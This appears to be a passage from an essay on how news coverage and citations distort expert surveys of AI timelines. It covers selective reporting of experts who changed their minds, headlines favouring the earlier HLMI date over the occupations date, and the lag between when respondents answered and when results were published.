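The press tends to cover scientists who change their minds more than those who repeat last year's opinion. Hinton's reversal came with his resignation from Google and drew interviews around the world. The *New Statesman* quoted Yann LeCun's objections in a profile of Hinton. Press coverage in 2023 therefore probably featured a far higher share of converts than there were among AI researchers.

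Selecting only experts who changed their minds in one direction can mislead readers. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI's importance, 15% of participants had clearly raised their estimates and 11% had clearly lowered them. The other three quarters had moved less or not at all. A journalist could write an accurate article about either of the first two groups, and the two articles would have opposite messages.

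Reports on the AI Impacts surveys also cite the earlier of the two dates more often, the same pattern Adamczewski found in academic articles. VentureBeat's headline gave a 50% chance that AI would beat humans at all tasks in 20 years. In the survey, the estimate for a 50% chance was 24 years for tasks and 93 years for occupations.

The organisers have not always reported both questions. In 2022 Grace opened with the 37-year estimate for HLMI and admitted in brackets to "biasedly" leaving out the question about occupations. When AI Impacts announced the 2023 results, it reported both questions and said the expected time had fallen by one to five decades, a range that includes the 13-year fall for HLMI and the 48-year fall for FAOL. Portfolio also gave both dates from the 2024 survey and explained that the answer depends on the question.

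Many headlines about the 2023 survey left out its predicted dates for general AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the headlines of early January 2024 as variations on one theme, a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. A reader could easily remember the survey as a warning and never learn that it also asked when general AI would arrive.

### Old answers in new publications

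Results can also be old by the time anyone reads them.

| Survey | When people answered | When results appeared |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2022 | June to August 2022 | August 2022, in preliminary form |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | October 2023 | January 2024 as a preprint, October 2025 in a journal |
| University College London | Summer 2024 | By April 2025 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | December 2024 | September 2026 |

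University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers before reasoning models came into use. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed this out, but a reader who saw only the publication date would assume that the respondents had known about these models.

AI Impacts' fourth survey had the longest delay between collecting responses and publishing them. In October 2025 Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon", but they appeared 11 months later, in September 2026. The respondents had answered in December 2024, before AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Portfolio noted that the data were more than 18 months old but considered them no less important. Although the results remain a good record of opinion at the time of the survey, they are a poor guide to opinion when they were published.

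The delay between the fourth survey and its publication may matter as much as the result. The predicted date for HLMI had shifted earlier by five years in the 14 months before the survey. At the same rate, it would have shifted by another seven or eight years in the 21 months before publication, but nobody knows whether it did.

The year in a survey's citation can be later than the year people answered it. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, call the survey with the 2047 date the most recent large one and cite it as 2025, the year of the journal version. By then the answers were more than two years old, and AI Impacts had already collected the next set. A reader who subtracts 2025 from 2047 gets 22 years, but the respondents had said 24. Writers can avoid this error by giving the month in which people answered and counting the remaining time from that month.

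The same forecast can mean different things a few weeks apart. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened its survey on 20 April 2026, METR's measurements showed that the longest software tasks AI could complete 80% of the time took a human expert 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while people were still answering, METR added a newer model at 3.1 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Someone who gave that answer in April expected the length to more than double, but someone who had seen the new figure expected almost no further progress. The criticism that the experts predicted a near-halt is therefore fair only for those who knew about the update when they answered.
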